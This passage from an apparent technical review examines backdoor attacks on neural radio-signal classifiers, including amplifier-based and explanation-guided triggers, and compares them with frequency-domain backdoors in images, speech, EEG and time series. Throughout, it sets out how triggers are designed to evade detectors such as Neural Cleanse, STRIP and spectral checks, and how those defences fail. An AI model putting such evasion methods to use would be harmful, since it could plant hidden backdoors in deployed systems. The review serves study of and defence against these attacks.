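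Clean labels also help hide an attack, because the label count described earlier can't detect it. That count would expose the 2024 fingerprinting attack. If the devices are equally common, relabelling makes the target class about two and a half times its normal size on ORACLE and about 14 times on WiSig. Salmi and Bogucka classify the wavelet attack as clean-label, so a label count would not expose it.

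Zhang and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones in efficiency and stealth and evades several advanced defences. According to Salmi and Bogucka, these include Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning. All three operate on the network or its outputs, so evading them would not show that the trigger is hard to see in a spectrogram, or even in the wavelet coefficients that carry it. The limit derived earlier also makes "undetectable" too strong a word for any trigger that works reliably.

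### Constraints in both domains at once

Designing a trigger for both domains, rather than only testing a finished one in both, requires a limit in each domain. By Parseval's identity, capping the trigger's total energy in both the waveform and the complex spectrum imposes the same limit twice. A frequency constraint restricts the design further only if it limits some frequencies more than others or caps the peak at any single frequency.

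Research on adversarial perturbations is closely related. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) perturb a transmitted signal under constraints in both time and frequency. The transmitter does this defensively, so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the signal's modulation. The two constraints are meant to prevent the eavesdropper from filtering out the perturbation, and they report better results than with the methods they used for comparison.

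A trigger has to share frequencies with the signal to survive filtering, which would also keep it out of the quiet parts of the spectrum. But a trigger that survives filtering can still be detected, as a strong tone in the middle of the band would be.

Applying the constraints of Wen and colleagues to a backdoor trigger would require testing how much poisoning the attack needs, whether clean accuracy holds, and whether a cleanly trained network ignores the trigger. Their experiment does not address these questions, and they had the opposite aim on the last one, since they wanted to affect a cleanly trained network.

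## Experiments with triggers added before transmission

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the transmitter perturbs a signal before sending it. In most backdoor experiments, the attacker instead edits stored recordings or, as with Tang and colleagues, samples already received. A trigger sent over the air passes through an amplifier, the channel and the receiver's electronics before reaching the network, and anyone in range can examine its spectrum. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), an evaluation of attacks on systems that sense people through Wi-Fi signals, notes that injected signals must satisfy the channel's constraints on propagation, synchronisation and power. As before, figures without a named source are original calculations.

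### What the channel does to a trigger

The effect depends on who sends the trigger. Write s for the signal, t for the trigger, h for the effect of a path through the air and w for noise. If the attacker controls the sender, and leaving the amplifier aside, the receiver gets

x = h ∗ (s + t) + w

If the attacker uses a second antenna, the trigger takes its own path:

x = h₁ ∗ s + h₂ ∗ t + w

A trigger added to the signal before transmission fades and rotates with it, but the strength, phase and timing of a trigger sent from a separate antenna all vary separately from the signal's. For a receiver that takes 20 million samples per second, a trigger from an antenna 15 metres further away arrives one sample later. At 2.4 GHz, moving the antenna back by about 6 centimetres reverses the trigger's sign. Under Rayleigh fading, a common model for links without a direct line of sight, the received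 power is below a tenth of its average about 10 per cent of the time.

Research on adversarial perturbations shows that the wireless channel can affect whether an attack works. Kim (2020) argued in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* that earlier attacks would fail under realistic conditions because they ignored the channel from the attacker to the receiver. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel did not fool a classifier at another receiver.

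*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reported a milder result from a hardware test that compared signals as sent with the same signals received over the air. Classifier performance dropped by 5.4 per cent for clean signals and 3.7 per cent for perturbed ones between the simulated data and reception at four feet. It changed by less than 1 per cent over the rest of the tested range, although the signal weakened by 11.8 dB. The perturbation was already part of the transmitted signal, so both travelled the same path, and the distances were short.

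A backdoor may withstand channel effects better than an adversarial perturbation does, because the network can learn the trigger in its altered forms if the poisoned training signals have passed through many different channels. This works only if the channels at deployment resemble those in training.

### A trigger made by the amplifier

Salmi and Bogucka posted two papers on triggers added before transmission in March 2026. The first, which they had presented at a 2025 conference, uses the distortion of a power amplifier. Its simulated signals use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which modern Wi-Fi also uses to divide data among many closely spaced subcarriers. Each symbol has 128 subcarriers, which an inverse DFT turns into 128 time samples. The transmitter then copies 32 of these samples to the front as a guard against echoes, for a total of 160.

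The amplifier clips any sample whose amplitude exceeds a threshold A, reducing the amplitude to A and keeping the phase. The signal then passes through a simulated fading channel with several paths, a random phase and Gaussian noise. The receiver applies clipping noise cancellation, which estimates the amplifier's distortion and subtracts it. A convolutional network then classifies the result as one of eleven modulation schemes.

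To poison a symbol, the attacker finds samples no more than 10 per cent below the threshold and raises them just above it, so that the amplifier clips them too. The trigger is the resulting difference in the amplifier's output. The attacker also changes the labels of the affected samples to the target class. In this system every sample has its own label, and the paper does not explain how the network's 160 outputs are combined into one class for the symbol.

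Poisoning 5 per cent of the symbols gave an ASR of about 95 per cent at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 8 dB, and above 92 per cent from −8 to 10 dB. The rotation trigger and an orthogonal-noise trigger had much lower ASRs at low SNR, below 80 per cent for one and below 70 per cent for the other. Clean accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the unpoisoned model's at every noise level.

The activation step is simulated less realistically than the poisoning step. The attacker trains a second network to imitate the amplifier, runs normal and poisoned symbols through it, and uses the difference between the outputs as an estimate of the trigger. In the attack scenario, the attacker transmits this estimate while a legitimate sender is transmitting, but Salmi and Bogucka's simulation adds it directly to the test symbol, so no amplifier, channel or timing error affects it.

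To justify this, they cite the 2019 rotation attack for the claim that fading does not affect triggers. A constant rotation does pass through any linear channel intact, because h ∗ (e^(jθ)s) = e^(jθ)(h ∗ s), but fading can alter a pattern sent from a second antenna.

The trigger also differs between training and testing. During training, it raises samples of a symbol that are already strong. During testing, the attacker adds a pattern from another, randomly chosen symbol, and that pattern has no fixed relation to the test symbol's peaks or phases. It is not obvious why a network that learned the first change should respond to the second.

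### Is the amplifier trigger strong enough?

The trigger is so small that the results at low SNR are hard to accept as they stand. OFDM samples behave roughly like complex Gaussian noise, so at the amplifier setting used, where A is 1.41 times the root-mean-square amplitude, the amplifier clips about 14 per cent of the samples in a normal symbol. Another 6 per cent, or about ten samples, lie in the range that the attacker pushes over the threshold. The change made by raising these samples to A has only about 0.05 per cent of the signal's power.

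At −8 dB, the noise has more than six times the signal's power. By the limit derived earlier, a trigger this weak can raise the ASR to at most about 6 percentage points above the false activation rate, compared with about 39 points at 8 dB. If the false activation rate were 9 per cent, which is chance for eleven classes, an ASR of 92 per cent at −8 dB would require a trigger with about 15 per cent of the signal's power.

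Read literally, the printed formulas allow a stronger trigger. They also change samples already above the threshold, and they add a real number to each complex sample, which pushes the sample over the threshold only if it points in the right direction. This could bring the change to about 2.5 per cent of the signal's power. The ceiling would then no longer conflict with the result at 8 dB, but it would still be about 43 points at −8 dB.

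So either the trigger in the simulation was stronger than described, perhaps because errors in the imitation amplifier added to it, or the network also assigned many clean signals to the target class. The second explanation is plausible at low SNR. Every OFDM sample mixes the data of all 128 subcarriers, so strong noise leaves the network little information to classify by, and it may default to one class. A false activation rate would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report one.

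### Defences and visibility

Three defences failed to detect the amplifier attack. Neural Cleanse gave every class an anomaly index between 0.92 and 1.13, below the threshold of 2. STRIP found an average entropy of 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, and its detection confidence stayed under 54 per cent. Activation clustering gave a silhouette score of about 0.07, while Salmi and Bogucka expected 0.4 for a detection.

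The paper explains the Neural Cleanse result by saying that an additive pattern cannot approximate clipping distortion, but its own test adds the triggers to the signals as patterns. The clustering test is also weaker than it looks, because it clusters a mix of clean and triggered test signals instead of splitting one class of the training set. If the clean signals come from many classes, two clusters may fit them poorly whether or not a backdoor exists.

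Salmi and Bogucka ran all their experiments in simulation and do not report the spectrum, bit errors or any check against a spectral mask. The simulation could not have shown a mask violation, because 128 samples for 128 subcarriers cover only the assigned band. Clipping spreads energy outside that band, but at this sampling rate the energy folds back into it.

A real spectrum display might not reveal the trigger either, because normal clipping already causes distortion with about 2 per cent of the signal's power. That is nearly fifty times the trigger's power if the attacker changes only the samples just below the threshold. The amplitudes are a better place to look because the attack leaves no samples between 0.9A and A, and only about one clean symbol in 4,000 would have none there by chance. A monitor close to the transmitter, with little noise or fading, could detect that gap, but a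 distant receiver probably could not.

### A trigger placed by explanation

In the second paper, Salmi and Bogucka choose where to put the trigger by identifying which part of the signal the classifier relies on. They use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which scores each part of an input by the average change in the network's output from including that part. Zhao and colleagues had done the same for RF fingerprinting with LIME.

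The attacker divides each OFDM symbol of 640 samples into 20 windows of 32 samples or 10 windows of 64. SHAP hides random sets of windows and measures how restoring one of them changes the target class's score. Hidden windows are replaced with pieces of other signals, half from the target class and half from the rest, to keep the symbol's power at a normal level. The attacker uses 100 random sets per window, averages the results over many symbols, and picks the one or two windows with the highest values.

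A signal's phase can be arbitrary, but SHAP might treat it as a meaningful feature. To prevent this, the attacker averages the samples in each window, finds the angle φ of that average and multiplies every sample by e^(−jφ). This rotates the window so that its average lies on the positive real axis. The attacker designs the trigger in this common orientation from typical target-class windows, then multiplies by e^(jφ) to restore the original phase.

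Restoring the phase this way also makes the trigger's phase vary with the content of its window, so averaging raw recordings would tend to cancel the trigger. A defender can counter this by normalising the windows in the same way before averaging, which would realign the triggers when the signal is strong.

The attacker is supposed to have access only to the training data, not the model. But the SHAP formula uses the output of the victim's model, which the attacker cannot yet query when poisoning the training set. The attack would need a substitute model, which the paper does not describe.

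The triggered test signals pass through a more complete simulated transmission than in the first paper, with an amplifier that saturates gradually, a three-path Rayleigh channel, a random phase for every symbol and three rounds of clipping noise cancellation. The table gives the ASR on a convolutional network for this attack and two rivals, one that adds noise at random positions and one built from orthogonal I and Q patterns.

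| SNR | Random positions | Orthogonal patterns | Explanation-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The advantage is large in heavy noise and disappears at 16 dB. Salmi and Bogucka attribute it to the choice of the most vulnerable part of the signal. Much of the success at low SNR may instead have nothing to do with the trigger. The noise power falls by a factor of about 1,600 between the first row and the last, yet the ASR of the guided attack rises by less than 12 percentage points.

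The same limit as before gives a rough check. The trigger's power is no higher than 15 dB below the signal's in the chosen window, and an example contains 14 symbols. Even if a 64-sample trigger appeared in all 14, it could raise the ASR at −16 dB by at most 45 points above the false activation rate, or about 60 with two windows. An ASR of 68.7 per cent therefore requires a false activation rate of at least 24 per cent with one window or 9 per cent with two. The printed scaling rule would make the trigger much weaker still. The paper does not give the false activation rate here either.

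The stated poisoning ratio of about 4 per cent also differs from the usual measure, which is the share of training examples the attacker changes. It is a "window size" of 20 divided by 512 samples, although 20 is the number of windows and each window holds 32 or 64 samples. Because it describes how much of a symbol the attacker changes, it cannot be compared with the 5 per cent in the first paper.

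### Transfer between models

Salmi and Bogucka tested the trigger on a fully connected network, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. At the lowest SNR, the first two came close to the convolutional network's 69 per cent, and above 10 dB they slightly exceeded its roughly 80 per cent. All three networks maintained their clean accuracy.

This suggests that the trigger transfers between architectures, as long as each model trains on the poisoned signals. All three models take I/Q samples, so the test does not show whether a spectrogram network would learn the same trigger.

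The reported results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP match the first paper's exactly, although the trigger, symbol length and simulated channel are different. Neither paper mentions the match, and counting the two sets of results as independent evidence would be unwise. Activation clustering had a detection rate of 8 per cent for this attack and 72 per cent for the orthogonal patterns.

This experiment also used no radio hardware, and the paper again does not report a spectrum, bit errors or a mask check. The trigger would raise the power in its window by at most about 0.14 dB, which is hard to see inside the band. Whether it spills outside the band depends largely on how abruptly it starts and stops. This simulation also could not show such spillover, because it used 512 subcarriers and 512 samples per symbol (before the guard copy).

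### When the channel is the trigger

An attacker can also use the channel as the trigger instead of modifying the transmitted signal. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack* (2025) applies this method to a system that sends images by radio and reconstructs them with a neural network. The trigger is either a particular fading distribution or noise with a particular spectrum. Natural changes in the channel can activate the backdoor, so the attacker does not need to transmit anything.

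Such a trigger can be visible. Anyone who measures the noise spectrum can see that it has changed, but may reasonably attribute the change to interference. Fading is harder to judge, because one measured gain could have come from several distributions. For the same reason, the network can distinguish the distributions only if each input contains enough separate gains.

A Chinese study uses a backdoor to protect the sender. The covert trigger consists of features of a MIMO channel (multiple-input multiple-output, a link with several antennas at each end), and it misleads an eavesdropper's classifier. This reverses the usual roles, because the eavesdropper is the one who would want to detect the backdoor.

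This kind of protection requires more than the defensive perturbations of Wen and colleagues, which target an eavesdropper's ordinary classifier. The sender must first get poisoned data or a backdoored model to the eavesdropper, so an eavesdropper who trains only on trusted recordings would be unaffected. The eavesdropper also receives the signal over a different channel from the intended receiver's, so the trigger has to be recognisable at a location the sender may not know.

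### Tests with real transmitters and receivers

Searches of preprint archives and the web in October 2026 found no published experiment that sent a backdoor trigger between real radios to attack a modulation classifier, an RF fingerprinting system or a Wi-Fi sensing system. The searches may have missed such an experiment.

There is comparable work in neighbouring fields. In *Demonstrating and Mitigating the Risk of an FEC-Based Hardware Trojan*, Subramani used a malicious circuit, with no neural network involved, to hide rogue data in transmitted symbols. Over-the-air tests showed that making the change less conspicuous made the attack less robust, and that profiling the channel noise could expose it. Liu, Shi and colleagues altered the preambles of Wi-Fi packets to mislead networks that sense human activity, and *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026)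 uses a surface with controllable reflections to imitate real channels. Both attack a model in use without tampering with its training.

The closest hardware test of a backdoor comes from radar. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a system that recognises six hand movements with a 76–81 GHz radar. The radar sends chirps, and a series of Fourier transforms turns the echoes into 32 heatmaps of distance and angle for each movement. The trigger is a two- or four-inch square of aluminium taped to the attacker's body.

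Bi and colleagues used SHAP to choose which heatmaps to poison and a radar simulator to choose where to place the metal. They collected the training data in a hallway and carried out the attacks in a classroom. With both choices optimised, the ASR was 84 per cent. It fell to 66 per cent with the metal in a poor position, 57 per cent with the first eight heatmaps poisoned instead of the best eight, and 48 per cent with neither choice optimised. With the metal hidden under clothing, the ASR was still 82 per cent.

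These results show that a trigger created by a physical object can survive real propagation and a real receiver. However, the attack used a high injection rate of 0.4, and clean accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to about 95 per cent when the attack made a push look like a pull, and to about 90 per cent for left and right swipes.

The classroom experiment lacks an important control, in which the attacker repeats the movements there without the metal. This would show how much the metal contributes. The poisoned heatmaps and the test attacks apparently came from the same classroom sessions, so the network may have learned something about the room or the attacker's movements as well as the metal. The system removes static clutter, which should limit the effect of the room. But the two sizes of metal worked equally well, even though the larger has four times the area, which suggests that the metal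 may not be the only cause.

Bi and colleagues judged the trigger's visibility by eye, from two heatmaps that look nearly the same. They proposed training a detector on heatmaps, or adding triggered examples with correct labels to the training data, but tested neither. Checking the transmitted spectrum would not help, because the metal only reflects the radar's own signal.

### What simulation can settle

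A simulated channel helps isolate causes because researchers can switch off the fading, the noise or the amplifier one at a time, keep the trigger's energy fixed and repeat the test thousands of times. If a trigger fails even in a simple simulated channel, it is unlikely to work over a real one. The explanation-guided attack worked at high SNR when its triggered signals went through the whole simulated chain, at least for the channel its designers chose. The amplifier attack has not been tested this way, because its test triggers did not pass through the channel.

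Hardware tests can include effects that a simulation's designers left out. A real receiver adjusts its gain to the incoming signal, starts recording at a slightly different moment each time and drifts in frequency. An amplifier's distortion can depend on earlier samples as well as the current one. Measuring what the trigger adds outside the signal's band requires a monitor that records a wider band while the transmitter sends the same data with and without the trigger. The intended receiver can count bit errors on the same transmissions.

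In RF fingerprinting, the attacker's radio adds its own fingerprint to everything it sends, including the trigger, so a backdoored model might respond to the attacker's hardware instead of the trigger pattern. Sending the same trigger from several radios, and sending signals without the trigger from the attacker's radio, would show which one the model responds to.

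## Evidence from images, speech, brain signals and other time series

In 2021, researchers working on images trained a second network to distinguish triggered spectra from clean ones, which none of the radio studies described so far did. Attackers have since designed triggers to evade that detector. Work on speech and other time series adds tests of filtering, loudspeaker playback and triggers chosen by frequency. These results need care when applied to radio, because a trigger in an image or speech counts as hidden if nobody sees or hears it, while a radio trigger has to go undetected by receivers and statistical tests. Values without a named source are original calculations.

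### Why image triggers left high-frequency traces

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to compare clean images with images containing eight published triggers. Frequency in an image measures how quickly colour changes from one pixel to the next. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so most of the energy is at low frequencies and the average spectrum falls roughly as 1/f². If the 1/f² relation describes power, a frequency 16 times higher normally has 1/256 of the power, so even a weak trigger can stand out at high frequencies.

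All eight triggers added high-frequency content to the images. A small patch is compact in space, so its energy spreads over many frequencies, as with a burst in I/Q samples. Blending in a faint copy of another picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Invisible perturbations computed under an l2 limit consisted largely of high frequencies. Triggers made by generative networks contain regular artefacts from the step that enlarges a small array into a full image.

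Zeng and colleagues trained a detector network on the DCTs of clean images and of images altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blended pictures. None of the published triggers was in the training data. Across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, the detector caught an average of 98.50 per cent of triggered images. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5 per cent of images with a white square, while a detector trained on pixels caught 1.4 per cent. The DCT is reversible, so the pixels contained the same information, but the network could use it far more easily after the transform.

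Half of each test set was clean, so the reported accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 2.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 12 per cent on German traffic signs. Without further training, the CIFAR-10 detector still caught nearly every patch in the traffic-sign images, but it also flagged 63 per cent of the clean ones. Retraining it on 100 clean and 100 altered traffic-sign images cut false alarms to about 17 per cent, but detection of the blended trigger fell from 96 to 46 per cent.

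The detector also depends on triggers having high-frequency traces. Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth trigger without these traces. It reached an attack success rate of 97.25 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. Applying a low-pass filter to ordinary patterns worked less well, with an average success rate of 75.54 per cent.

Retraining the detector on one of these filtered patterns taught it to recognise only that pattern. When retrained on the computed smooth trigger instead, it reached 82.49 per cent accuracy on that trigger and caught 89.37 per cent of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. A smooth trigger therefore evades a detector trained only on rough ones, but not necessarily one trained on smooth examples.

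### How later attacks answered the detector

A trigger designed in the frequency domain can still be visible there. The FIBA attack mixes low-frequency components from a second image into the first, and FTrojan alters selected middle or high frequencies. According to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), both attacks are visible in the spectrum. A change confined to chosen frequencies can be faint in every pixel but concentrated in the spectrum.

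The network's behaviour can also expose a frequency-domain trigger. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) measured which frequencies most affected a network's output. In networks backdoored by FIBA, FTrojan and a similar attack, the set of most influential frequencies changed sharply when the trigger was present, and the paper uses this shift for detection.

Gao and colleagues designed their attack, DUBA, to be hidden in both the image and its spectrum. It uses wavelets to add fine detail from another image. It then restores the clean image's Fourier amplitudes but keeps the altered phases, so a plot of the amplitudes shows no difference. By Parseval's identity, the complex spectrum still changes as much as the image does. The rotation trigger for radio is hidden in the same way.

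The next step applies the DCT twice and mixes the altered image with the clean one after each transform. Because the DCT is linear, the printed procedure gives the same result as averaging the two images directly, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a deeper fusion than ordinary mixing. At their setting of 0.7, the altered image has a weight of 0.49, which reduces the trigger's energy to about 24 per cent of its earlier value. This step therefore hides the trigger by weakening it and leaves its spectral shape unchanged.

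DUBA reached an attack success rate of about 99 per cent or more on every dataset and network tested. Gao and colleagues also ran Zeng's type of detector on five attacks:

| Attack | Triggered images detected |
|---|---|
| White square | 91.72% |
| Blended picture | 96.41% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 68.95% |
| FIBA | 58.2% |
| DUBA | 49.96% |

Because the detector caught fewer than half of the DUBA images, they conclude that DUBA bypasses it, but they do not report the false alarm rate. If the detector flagged 2.3 per cent of clean images, as in the original CIFAR-10 test, catching half of the triggered ones would be useful to a defender. They also did not retrain the detector on DUBA's trigger, although retraining had improved detection of smooth triggers.

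The 2024 attacks by Qiao, Liu and their colleagues instead change the low frequencies, where natural images already have most of their energy. This avoids the high-frequency trace but still leaves the small shift in the average spectrum described earlier, which LADDER's theorem on equal distances does not rule out.

*FreqDoor* (2026) tested the choice of frequencies in models that process images and text together. It kept a backdoored model fixed and restricted the trigger to one frequency band at a time. For InstructBLIP, the attack success rate was 50.4 per cent with low frequencies, 4.0 per cent with middle frequencies and 3.2 per cent with high ones. The high-frequency version looked much closer to the original, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 47.68 decibels compared with 29.23. PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the energy of the change, so a higher figure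 means a smaller change.

*FreqDoor* interprets this as a trade-off between effectiveness and visual stealth. But the PSNR gap means the low-frequency change had about 70 times the energy of the high-frequency one, which may explain much of the low-frequency change's success. A test at equal energy would separate the effect of frequency from that of strength. The model had also learned the full trigger, so the result shows which band this backdoor relied on but doesn't establish which bands a network could learn.

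Looking for energy where clean signals have little is useful for I/Q data too, but the frequencies to check are different. Once the receiver removes the carrier, zero frequency is the centre of the channel, and Wi-Fi leaves the subcarrier there empty, so a very low-frequency trigger could fall in a quiet part of a Wi-Fi spectrum. PSNR also doesn't carry over as a measure of stealth, because it doesn't capture whether the change breaks a constellation or raises the power between channels. A detector trained on one radio dataset may raise many false alarms on another, because bandwidths and sample rates vary so much.

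### A trigger that people cannot hear

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that recognise spoken commands, using a 21 kHz tone as the trigger. Most people cannot hear a tone that high, but many microphones can record it. The dataset's 16 kHz sample rate was too low to represent the tone, so the researchers first converted the recordings to 44.1 kHz.

This conversion adds no speech above 8 kHz, the highest frequency the original recordings could contain, so the tone was the only sound in that part of the spectrum. Listeners could not hear it, but it would appear as a clear line in a spectrogram covering the full frequency range. A network also has little other sound to separate the tone from, which may help explain why so few poisoned examples were enough.

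In their main tests on convolutional networks, Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 recordings, or 0.59 per cent of the training data in the ten-word task and 0.21 per cent in the thirty-word task. With long tones as triggers, the attack success rate approached 100 per cent. The networks took mel-frequency cepstral coefficients as input, a compact summary of the spectrum in successive 25-millisecond windows, so a longer tone affected more of the input. For very short triggers, splitting the tone into five pieces spread across the recording often worked better than keeping it whole.

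At high volume, Koffas and colleagues could hear a slight click at the start of the trigger. The sudden onset probably caused it, because a tone that begins abruptly also has energy at other frequencies, some of them audible.

They then played the tone to an Android phone running a backdoored network. In a silent room, the trigger worked more than 80 per cent of the time through home cinema speakers up to a metre away, but through a laptop it worked reliably only when the phone was right beside it. When someone spoke, the tone was too weak to override the speech. The test therefore showed that the trigger could make the phone report a word nobody had said, but not that it could reliably change a spoken word.

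Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that a low-pass filter could defeat the attack but did not test one. It very likely would, because a filter can remove a 21 kHz tone without affecting the frequencies that matter for speech. Converting the recording to 16 kHz, a rate often preferred for speech recognition, would also remove the tone if the software applies a low-pass filter first. Without that filter, the tone would reappear at 5 kHz, where people can hear it.

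Radio has no frequency range that the equipment records but its users cannot perceive, because an engineer can display every frequency in an I/Q recording. The closest equivalent is a tone inside the recorded band but outside the signal's channel. A channel filter would remove this tone, and a spectrum display would show it. Both methods are less effective against a trigger that shares the signal's frequencies.

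### STEP tests what survives a disturbance

Later speech attacks use triggers that a low-pass filter would not remove, such as a change of emotion or the echo of a particular room. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for these triggers as well as for simple tones. The detector needs only the label the model gives each recording, and it trains only on clean recordings.

STEP disturbs each incoming recording in two ways. Like STRIP, it mixes the recording with other speech and treats a label that rarely changes as a sign of a trigger. It also applies 11 milder changes, including noise, room echo, low-pass filtering and small speed changes. A clean input should keep its label under these, so frequent label changes suggest a fragile trigger. For each kind of disturbance, a one-class classifier learns the normal pattern of label changes and scores how far a new input departs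 from it. STEP then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean recordings.

The table compares STEP with STRIP, which uses only the mixing test. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered inputs it misses equals the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags.

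| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Spectral change | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Emotional speech | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Musical effect | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
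| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STEP's advantage over STRIP comes from triggers that transform the whole recording, which often fail when mixed with other speech. STRIP already detected added sounds almost perfectly. The datasets in these experiments are sampled at 16 kHz, so a truly ultrasonic tone would require resampling, as in the 2021 attack.

An average equal error rate of 4.54 per cent is low for a detector with so little access to the model. But if one recording in a thousand had a trigger, only about 2 per cent of the alarms at that threshold would be correct. Each decision also takes 27 queries to the model, including one for the original recording.

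When Wang and colleagues used a different network for the same speaker-recognition task, AUROC was 98.32 per cent. It fell to 92.6 and 91.5 per cent when they changed both the network and the task. They also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them with three consumer devices. STEP detected every recording on which the attack succeeded, but each combination of attack, task and device had only ten recordings.

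SCALE-UP checks whether a label stays the same when the input gets louder. It performed no better than guessing in the main tests because the speech models normalised the loudness of each recording, which cancelled the change. On another system without this normalisation, its AUROC exceeded 98 per cent. It would also fail on a radio receiver that applies root-mean-square normalisation.

STEP's two kinds of disturbance could work for modulation classifiers, with random phase rotation and weak noise among the mild changes. Turning the signal to another angle should then break a rotation trigger. But the clean network must tolerate the same changes. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's network lost much of its accuracy when they rotated its inputs, so testing it this way would cause many false alarms. RF fingerprinting is harder still, because filtering may alter the hardware features that identify the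 device.

### Pulses and filters in brain signals

Room echo filters the whole recording, whereas a tone is added to it. Two triggers proposed for electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure voltages at scalp electrodes, differ in the same way. One adds narrow pulses at regular intervals, and the other applies an adversarial filter, chosen to mislead the classifier, that alters every sample.

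Suppose a one-second EEG recording, sampled 256 times per second, contains eight equal one-sample pulses spaced 32 samples apart. Their full spectrum has lines at multiples of 8 Hz, occupying 32 of the 256 bins. Since 8 × 32 = 256, this pattern is exactly as compact as Donoho and Stark's bound allows. Its peak power per frequency bin is a quarter of its peak power per sample. EEG power generally falls as frequency rises, so the upper lines would be easier to see.

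The same pulses can look different in spectrograms with different window lengths. A 16-sample window contains at most one pulse, which appears as a vertical stripe, while a 128-sample window contains four, which produce horizontal lines 8 Hz apart. A defender who tries only one window length may therefore look for the wrong shape.

Filtering would weaken the pulses without necessarily removing them. If software keeps only 7 to 30 Hz, the lines at 8, 16 and 24 Hz remain, and the spikes become a ripple with about 19 per cent of the original energy and peak amplitude. Some systems also subtract the average of all electrodes from each one, which would completely remove pulses that are identical on every electrode.

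An adversarial filter may combine successive samples, different electrodes or both. It leaves neither spikes nor isolated spectral lines, and it cannot create energy at a frequency where every electrode has none. A filter that raises the amplitude by 10 per cent at frequencies that carry half the signal's energy produces a normalised mean squared error of 0.005 and raises the power at those frequencies by only 0.8 decibels. Natural variation could easily hide this in one recording, but an average over many would reveal a consistent change in the spectrum.

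EEG resembles radio more than images or speech do, because neither has a listener or viewer whose perception sets a natural standard for stealth. Pulses behave much the same way in I/Q data as in EEG. However, a filter applied to a whole radio packet also affects the preamble, so equalisation can cancel the filter, whereas EEG has no known preamble from which to make that correction.

Changes that treat I and Q differently are roughly analogous to filters that mix electrodes. Raising only I by 5 per cent adds a mirror image of the spectrum, with positive and negative frequencies swapped, about 32 decibels below the signal. If the channel is not centred in the recording, the image may fall in a quiet region. Real transmitters have similar imbalances, and fingerprinting networks can use them to identify a device, so such a trigger might also mislead a clean network.

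### FreqBack matches the trigger to the model

A trigger's success depends on both its own spectrum and the network it targets, because networks respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) used this fact to choose frequencies for image triggers. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to time series in an attack called FreqBack.

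Huang and colleagues first measure a frequency heatmap by adding a small disturbance to one frequency band at a time and recording how much the network's average error rises. In their example, recurrent networks were more sensitive to low frequencies, and convolutional and self-attention networks to middle and high ones. The energy of earlier triggers was often in bands to which the network was less sensitive, which they consider the root cause of those triggers' poor results.

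FreqBack steers the trigger's spectrum towards the heatmap, then alternates between updating the trigger and retraining the network. The attacker controls the training, as in Tang and colleagues' radio attack. A penalty meant to hide the trigger in both domains has the form

‖p‖² + ‖F⁻¹(p)‖²

where p is the trigger's spectrum and F⁻¹ turns it back into a time series. By Parseval's identity, this limits the same total energy twice, so it does not prevent peaks at particular times or frequencies. The heatmap doesn't prevent them either, since it describes what the network responds to, not where the clean signal is strong.

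The main results cover five datasets and five networks per dataset. In the harder version of the test, each triggered input has its own randomly chosen target class. The table gives percentages averaged over the five networks. The static trigger replaces part of each series with noise.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without attack | Static: clean accuracy | Static: attack success | FreqBack: clean accuracy | FreqBack: attack success |
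|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | 83.8 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 95.5 |
| Electric devices | 68.7 | 64.6 | 86.4 | 66.9 | 98.6 |
| Epilepsy (motion sensors) | 94.9 | 80.7 | 63.3 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| UWave (gestures) | 78.6 | 60.5 | 44.8 | 79.5 | 91.1 |
| Eye state from EEG | 96.0 | 79.5 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |

Success rates differed widely between networks, which the averages do not show. On UWave, the static trigger succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time with a convolutional network but 15.9 per cent with a recurrent one. This resembles the radio result in which spread noise worked on a convolutional network and often failed on a gated recurrent unit. But on the electric devices data, the same static trigger succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with both recurrent networks, so the pattern is not general.

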